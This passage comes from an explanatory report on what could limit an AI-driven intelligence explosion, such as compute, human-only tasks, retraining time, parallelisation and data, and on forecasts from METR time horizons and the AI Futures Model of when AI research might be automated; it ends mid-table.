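Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, though the two may define training differently. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would matter little, but any change over time could distort both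 results. This is a bigger problem for the frontier version, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The version with raw compute has better data, but it fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should have barely changed the estimate. Instead, the adjustment moved the estimate from strong substitutes to near-perfect complements.

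The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage would raise the limit that compute places on progress only once, but the limit would keep rising if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues point out that developers already make some predictions from very small models, and that more research could improve them. Software progress could also reduce the compute each experiment needs or shift research towards methods that need fewer experiments.

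Companies could test this by recording how often results from small models hold at full scale, and whether the smallest useful experiment grows along with their largest models. AI researchers disagree about how serious a limit compute is. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

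### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour could also run short, if AI can't do some parts of the research. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, called Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, the speedup of the whole is:

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job gets only about 65% faster. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the job would be only 67% faster, because the other 60% would take as long as before. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, the whole job would be ten times as fast.

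Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the proportions of different kinds of work stay the same. A company could change how it does research. If human judgement about experiments were scarce, for example, it could have AI run 50 versions of each human-approved experiment instead of five. This would waste some compute but save human time.

Allowing for such changes raises the ceiling considerably. Tadepalli derives a formula for the most research a fixed human team could produce with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the maximum is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the team could do alone, where σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. When σ is zero, the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

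| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speedup at σ = 0 | Maximum speedup at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | About 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | About 130,000-fold |

A few hard-to-automate tasks therefore slow research much less if the work can be reorganised around them. The maximum speed-up also rises quickly as AI takes over more of the remaining work. Going from 90% to 99% automation removes nine-tenths of the work still done by humans.

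Nobody knows which tasks AI will automate last. Many of the researchers in the interviews expected that coming up with ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two of them thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

These limits will vary between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI that greatly accelerates software design might therefore do much less for cancer treatment.

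### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli uses the ceiling on human work to derive a fuller test for a software intelligence explosion. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI progress into two parts:

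- **Capability:** the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency:** the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

If AI gets faster and faster at its own tasks but doesn't take on new ones, the work still has to wait for people to do the rest. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slowest essential activity comes to account for most of the total cost.

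If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the size of the workforce limits progress. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. Teaching the AI to do more tasks lets the company use this labour better, but the total can never exceed the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. The company can run more AI researchers on the same chips only if the AI becomes more efficient.

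Both parts therefore have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses this as two kinds of returns, each of which must be above 1:

Efficiency returns = λη/β

Capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When the level of technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ per cent. If we measure technology by its efficiency, η is 1 and the efficiency returns are λ/β, the familiar *r*. In the long run, progress depends on the lower of the two returns, however fast the other improves.

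In this model, AI's share of the tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, and progress can still accelerate into an explosion if the human share shrinks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of automation, which researchers can measure before automation is complete.

The model also explains why complementary tasks need not stop the loop, even though complementary experiments do stop it in Whitfill and Wu's analysis. AI can keep taking over tasks from people, so human labor, the scarce input, matters less and less. A better AI researcher doesn't reduce the need for chips in the same way, unless it finds methods that need smaller experiments.

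### From time horizons to a share of research

Researchers have published several estimates of efficiency, but capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has released only the overall shares. Tadepalli instead measures capability with METR's time horizons.

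The method measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. To find the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli then needs to know how much of their working time researchers spend on tasks of each length.

Tadepalli uses the human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much work is in tasks above a given length. That amount falls roughly as a power of the length, with an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people can do. If people still have to do 10% of the work, one doubling reduces this to 4% and another to 1.6%.

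Time horizons have been doubling every 131 days since 2023, but larger training runs account for part of this growth. A software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% of the growth that an earlier study attributes to better algorithms. With software progress alone, the time horizon would double about every 285 days, and the human share of the work would shrink by about 69% a year.

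Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two rates, and allowing for substitution between tasks, gives capability returns of 3.45. This means each doubling of research input multiplies the most a fixed human team could achieve by about 11, though the company needs enough AI labour to make use of that higher limit.

The conversion makes two strong assumptions: that models succeed at every task below a certain length and fail at every longer one, and that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests. Real models have no such sharp cutoff, but Tadepalli replies that only the growth of the horizon enters the calculation, and METR found the same growth rate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time as for those they complete half the time. The second assumption is harder to defend. If research involves more very long projects than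 the tests do, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for the exponent, 0.52, a doubling removes only about 30% of the remaining human work.

### Results of 200,000 simulations

The efficiency condition is much closer to its threshold. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a central estimate that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. In the model, reducing the returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

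To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations. Each one drew a value for efficiency growth, staff growth, time-horizon growth, the share of that growth due to software, the mix of task lengths and the ease of substitution between tasks. The draws gave the following results:

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
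| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The capability condition held in 85% of simulations and the efficiency condition in 56%, but both held in fewer than 56%, so a forecaster who checked only one would be too confident in an explosion. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns.

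The pace of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth. Better data on time horizons alone would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

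The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Equally reasonable ranges would give a different share, especially since the central estimate for efficiency is so close to the threshold. One of the four efficiency estimates, based on the price of running openly available models, would put the efficiency returns at 1.36 if used alone. Another, which counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, would put them at about 0.1.

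The ratio also compares different periods, because the figures for staff begin in late 2022 while those for running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025. The calculation assumes that future returns will resemble past ones. Even if every input were accurate, the 49% would depend on the model being right.

The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it could predict an explosion even if those researchers spent most of their time waiting to test their ideas. Adding this limit would reduce the share of simulations with an explosion, unless research could easily progress without more experiments.

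Another omission works in the opposite direction. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at an existing task, but such an AI might find approaches that no number of human researchers would find. The model also can't describe what happens once AI does all the research, because it assumes people always do some of the work. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely of the two to hold the loop back, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

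### Training time

Even with plenty of chips and no human tasks left, a company would need time to train each new model. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant process that would still take time, and say that runs can currently last three months or more. If every round of the loop required training a new model from scratch, and training never got faster, each round would take at least that long.

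Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, finds that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, because a company can use better algorithms to shorten training. If efficiency doubles, the company can train a model with twice the effective compute in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time.

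In the note's central case without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, the company also has to halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger when acceleration is faster. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the pace doubles after about 2.6 efficiency doublings, so one more would make acceleration take almost 40% longer.

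This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress speeds up. The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly while training runs still take 100 days. Forethought modelled this case with algorithms improving about ten times faster than today. The table gives the number of months before the output of Forethought's model goes to infinity.

| Doublings needed for the pace to double | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
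|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that if the first fully automated system takes three months to train, an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. Retraining time therefore matters most to forecasts in which the explosion lasts weeks or a few months, and much less to those that allow two or three years.

Companies could avoid some of the delay by improving a model without replacing it. They can give it better tools, do further post-training, or make it cheaper to run. Forethought's calculations leave out these improvements, which could allow much faster progress. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such changes can achieve, and each probably has limits unless developers also improve the underlying model.

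The calculation also assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs. Much of training is a sequence of steps that each depend on the last. If a company could no longer speed up those steps, retraining could delay an explosion by much more than 20%.

### How much work can happen at once

The same problem affects research as a whole. The standard equation allows for duplicated effort, but it assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. If λ is ½, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times faster, so a year's work takes under four days. With a million times as many, progress is 1,000 times faster and it takes under nine hours. Many experiments take longer than that to run, so the equation must fail at some point.

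*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates this with a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them join the team. They have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build the simulator first.

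AI research faces similar limits. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten an experiment whose later calculations depend on the earlier ones. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, just storing all the versions with today's technology would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

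Researchers also have to coordinate. A million AI systems are useful only if they can find different things to work on, learn from each other's results and combine what they discover. Trammell calls the tools for this parallelisation technology. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example, because it lets one project use more compute productively at once.

Trammell's question is how fast this technology improves as the AI workforce grows. The answer determines what happens to a loop that would otherwise explode:

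| Improvement in parallelisation technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce grows | The standard forecast holds |
| Slower than the workforce, but faster than AI technology as a whole | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

An explosion on fixed inputs still requires an *r* above 1, but that is no longer enough. This is a serious gap in the standard evidence, because historical estimates of *r* come from periods when research teams were far smaller than an automated workforce would be. Coordination tools may have improved fast enough for those teams but might not improve fast enough for millions of AI researchers.

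AI systems that do research might be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in the number who can work together productively. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI systems to vary more in how they think than people do, but today's systems vary much less than people.

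Nobody has good measurements of this limit yet. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how quickly that point moves. The period needs to be fixed because progress would also slow over a longer one as the easy improvements ran out.

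Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The argument mainly weakens forecasts of when the explosion would happen, since an equation that leaves out this limit will tend to place very fast growth too early.

### Data and the checking of answers

AI systems also need data to learn from. Most early progress in language models relied on text from the internet and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Experts may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

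Genewein and colleagues describe a related possibility, the abstraction barrier. If AI systems learn mainly from human work, they might become very good at using existing concepts but be unable to invent new ones. A system trained on everything physicists wrote before 1900 might solve that period's problems brilliantly but never arrive at quantum mechanics. The barrier is still a hypothesis, and it would limit how far AI could go more than it would delay the start of the loop.

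In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. As long as the model sometimes succeeds, it can produce new training data without a person having to solve the problem first.

Much of AI research suits this method. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research with biology, where a test might involve growing cells or treating patients. Feedback from such tests is slower, more expensive and often less clear, so AI may improve much more slowly at biology.

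Even within AI research, there is no such automatic check for choosing research questions, because a question's value may become clear only after months of work and a large training run. The method could be extended by having models judge their own answers, but this works only if they can recognise a good answer more reliably than they can produce one. Good training data are especially scarce for separating good ideas from bad ones, the skill that some interviewees worried about.

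This limit also affects Tadepalli's estimate of capability. METR's tests use software and research tasks that it can score. If AI improves faster on such tasks than on open-ended research, time horizons will overstate how quickly people's share of the work is shrinking. AI could then keep improving on the easily checked tasks for some time while the remaining human work fell by much less than 60% per doubling.

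Interviewees disagreed about how much data matters. One saw no other clear limit but thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Cunningham and colleagues cite the opposing argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If that continues, a fixed supply of data would become increasingly valuable, much as fixed hardware does when software improves.

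### Loops through chips and the wider economy

All these limits apply to a loop that runs through software alone. If chips are the scarce input, AI could help design better ones, build more of them, or increase the economic output that pays for them. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can also expand its research with more compute much faster than a society can educate more human researchers.

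*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as a network. Research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

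Two loops that would each fade alone can therefore produce an explosion together. Suppose ten units of progress in software lead to seven more in software and five in chips, while ten units in chips lead to seven more in chips and five in software. If both sectors start with ten units, progress in each rises from 10 to 12 to 14.4 over successive rounds, whereas without the connection it would fall from 10 to 7 to 4.9. An *r* below 1 for software rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, but not an explosion that includes hardware.

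In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches infinity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about the model, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at only 13% task automation.

The 13% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it assumes that human-only tasks cause no bottlenecks. Its model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so enough AI labour can always make up for slow growth in human work. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker would contribute less than the last, and growth would gradually slow. The column acknowledges that such bottlenecks are important but argues that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Tadepalli's capability condition involves the same race between automation and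 human-only work, but here it applies to the whole economy.

The evidence for this reply is theoretical. Chan and colleagues accept that sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research could overcome the bottlenecks, but note that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. The wider loop also includes slow processes that a software loop avoids, such as building chip factories and power stations.

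A shortage of chips could therefore change the date and shape of an explosion without ruling one out. Software progress might speed up for a year, slow as chips for experiments ran short, and speed up again several years later when AI-designed factories began to produce enough of them. A forecaster who estimates a 40% chance of an explosion on fixed hardware should estimate a higher chance of an explosion by any route, with much of the added probability in later years.

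## Estimating when the loop will begin to drive progress

Growth equations and bottlenecks concern what happens once AI does much of the research. To say when that will be, forecasters usually look for something measurable that rises as AI gets better at research, then work out when it will be high enough. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which onset to date.
2. Choose an indicator, such as the length of task that AI can complete.
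3. Choose the level of the indicator that would amount to onset.
4. Extrapolate the indicator's trend to that level.
5. Widen the interval around the resulting date to allow for mistakes in the first four steps.

Extrapolating models' scores is simple arithmetic. Choosing the score to extrapolate to is much harder, because nobody has yet seen a company run its research without human researchers, so we don't know how such a company's models would score.

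Most dated forecasts concern onset (b), when AI does most or all of the research, and many use METR's time horizons as the indicator.

### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to show how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

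The curve rests on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from 10 to 20. If halving a task's length always doubles a model's odds of success, a model with a 27-hour horizon has even odds on a 27-hour task, two-to-one odds at 13.5 hours, and four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance, at just under seven hours.

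METR found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or 196 days, between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates show faster growth. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), puts the doubling time at 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and at 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

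Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. The January revision expanded the set from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 with the revised one. The revision lowered the scores of some older models and raised those of newer ones. A version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over six doublings, the difference in doubling time adds up to almost seven months.

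Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line. Task difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, includes this easier range and could overstate the pace of progress at longer horizons.

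More recent results suggest that the exaggeration is small. On METR's revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch. Two models are limited evidence of a trend, but their pace is close to the November estimate.

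The doubling time is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. The doubling time would also be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

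### Extrapolating from 27 hours

The wait for a longer horizon is the number of doublings needed, multiplied by the time each one takes:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working month of 167 hours is about six times the current horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the current horizon, or 6.2 doublings away. Counting from late November 2026 gives these dates:

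| Time per doubling | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% less each time | 9 months (August 2027) | 17 months (April 2028) |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, expects progress to slow, with a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, and argues that companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute.

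The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such return yet. If the current pace lasts until the end of 2027 and each doubling takes seven months after that, models would reach year-long tasks around mid-2029.

The case for a faster pace is that AI will help build its successors. A steady fall in errors could also make horizons grow faster and faster.

The next table starts from the forecast of 22 months to year-long tasks and changes one assumption at a time.

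| Changed assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes seven months | 21 months later |
| Month-long tasks are enough | 13 months earlier |
| Ten-year tasks are necessary | 12 months later |
| Models must succeed 80% of the time | 7 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 5 months earlier |
| The true current horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 4 months later |

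The 80% row uses the earlier supposition that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success.

The forecast date depends most on the doubling time. With 6.2 doublings to go, each extra month per doubling adds more than six months to the wait. The required level has the next largest effect, and errors in the current horizon have the smallest. A forecaster can therefore work with a fairly poor measurement of today's models, but needs to know whether the trend will last.

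### From a time horizon to automated research

Reaching year-long tasks in October 2028 would amount to onset (b) only if models' success on METR's tasks carried over to the work of an AI company, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

A 50% success rate is low for a long project. If a model fails at a ten-minute coding task, someone can check the result and try again, but a failed year-long project may waste a lot of compute before anyone notices. A reader's comment on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that horizons for 80% success seemed to have returned to their older, slower trend after o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Horizons for 50% success showed no clear slowdown. The comment relied on only a few models, and METR had earlier found the same growth rate for both success rates.

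The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to onset (b).

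Even in software, an automatic check can pass work that isn't good enough to use. One of the studies in METR's *Notes* examined code that AI agents had written for a well-known set of programming problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code that passed the tests. If the same were true of METR's own tasks, a 50% success rate would mean usable work only about a quarter of the time. Human feedback might fix many of these failures, but then the research would not be fully automated.

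METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. In the January revision, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the consequences in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

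In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR's judgement is useful because it concerns research itself, though it applies to only one model.

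The largest discrepancy between benchmarks and real work appears in data from inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's benchmark with the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI improved on real work at the current pace on METR's benchmark, it would reach any given level 18 months later than the benchmark suggests. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than that, so the delay could be longer.

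Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and instead converted their scores on Epoch's capabilities index into time horizons, so some of the 33-fold gap may come from the conversion. Real tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in how much background a person brings to them. But even an eightfold gap would add almost 11 months to the benchmark date, so a forecaster should not treat that date as the date of automated research.

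Onset (b) may come sooner than the year-long threshold implies, because research teams rarely do a year's work as one indivisible task. They break it into experiments that take days or weeks. An AI system could do the same if it could plan the project and detect when the plan was failing, so the ability to complete month-long tasks might be enough. Tadepalli avoids choosing a single threshold by converting horizons into a share of research.

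Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people widely share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The graph supports the narrower conclusion that AI is rapidly becoming able to do longer software tasks with clear goals. Using it to estimate when onset (b) will occur also requires estimating how far AI lags behind on messier work.

### The AI Futures Model

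The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its April 2025 scenario AI 2027, has built the most detailed public model for this purpose. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes after onset (a), in the labour-uplift sense, but before onset (b), because people could still be choosing research directions and interpreting experiments.

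The model projects the growth of effective compute, including growth from AI speeding up research. The forecast also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first, the forecasters chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and estimated the effective compute required to reach it.

The choice of horizon was largely a judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months. Together with new data, the two changes moved his median for the Automated Coder from late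 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the group had two more indicators: revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about what level would indicate an Automated Coder. In a simple illustration, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

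Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the wait. The current uplift matters much more, and it is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which would cut the wait from 21 months to 13. An uplift of 1.2, at the top of the range METR had found in a study with other developers, would extend it to 33 months. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

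Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three indicators gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each indicator is used only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The same model then projects when AI will reach that amount, so an error in the projection would affect all three dates.

Each forecaster also adjusted the results for considerations outside the model. In August, their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

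| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters agree fairly well on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart, even though they work together, use the same model and see the same evidence. Current trends are little help in estimating how likely progress is to stall, so the late dates depend mostly on judgement.

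In November, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the group to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a version of onset (b), though people could still contribute to a mixed team. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

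Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments points to July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and its employees' reports of labour uplift point to mid-2028.

The full model gives the earliest date. The forecasters ran it with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

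The February 2027 estimate deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Such a low probability suggests that either the observation or the model may be wrong, but keeping only the runs that match the observation assumes that both are right. The observation is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to three times its historical pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

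### Other forecasts and what they date

Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's trend since 2024, in which the time horizon doubles about every three months, and tentatively find that by mid-2028 AI could do tasks that take an expert several months. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives a similar horizon of between six and seven working months. Many AI research projects take no longer than that. But these extrapolations estimate when AI could do individual projects, while onset (b) requires AI to do most or all of the research.

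OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Both milestones are closer to onset (b). If METR's current trend continues, the horizon will be about three and a half working months at the end of March 2028 and about 20 working months at the end of that year, so Clark's date allows about two and a half more doublings than OpenAI's.

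A target differs from a forecast because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or attract investors. OpenAI also decides what to call an automated researcher, so it can influence what counts as success. These 2028 dates are not all independent, because Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are among Chan's co-authors, and people who follow the field closely have all seen METR's chart.

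Forecasts that predict later dates tend to assume slower trends or require more complete automation. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model that has eight inputs. In February 2026, he used it to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032, according to METR's notes. Using a threshold of 99% instead of "most" could explain part of the later date, since the last few per cent may take years. Kwa also made his forecast before the rapid progress of the following nine months.

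The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a date for an earlier event, onset (a), using a large speed-up in research and development as the test. If the pace of early 2026 continued through 2027, it forecasts time horizons of about six months in early 2028, enough for AI to make companies' research and development about twice as fast. Human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. A slowdown is more likely, according to the essay, and would make both dates later.

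| Forecast | Date | Event | Onset |
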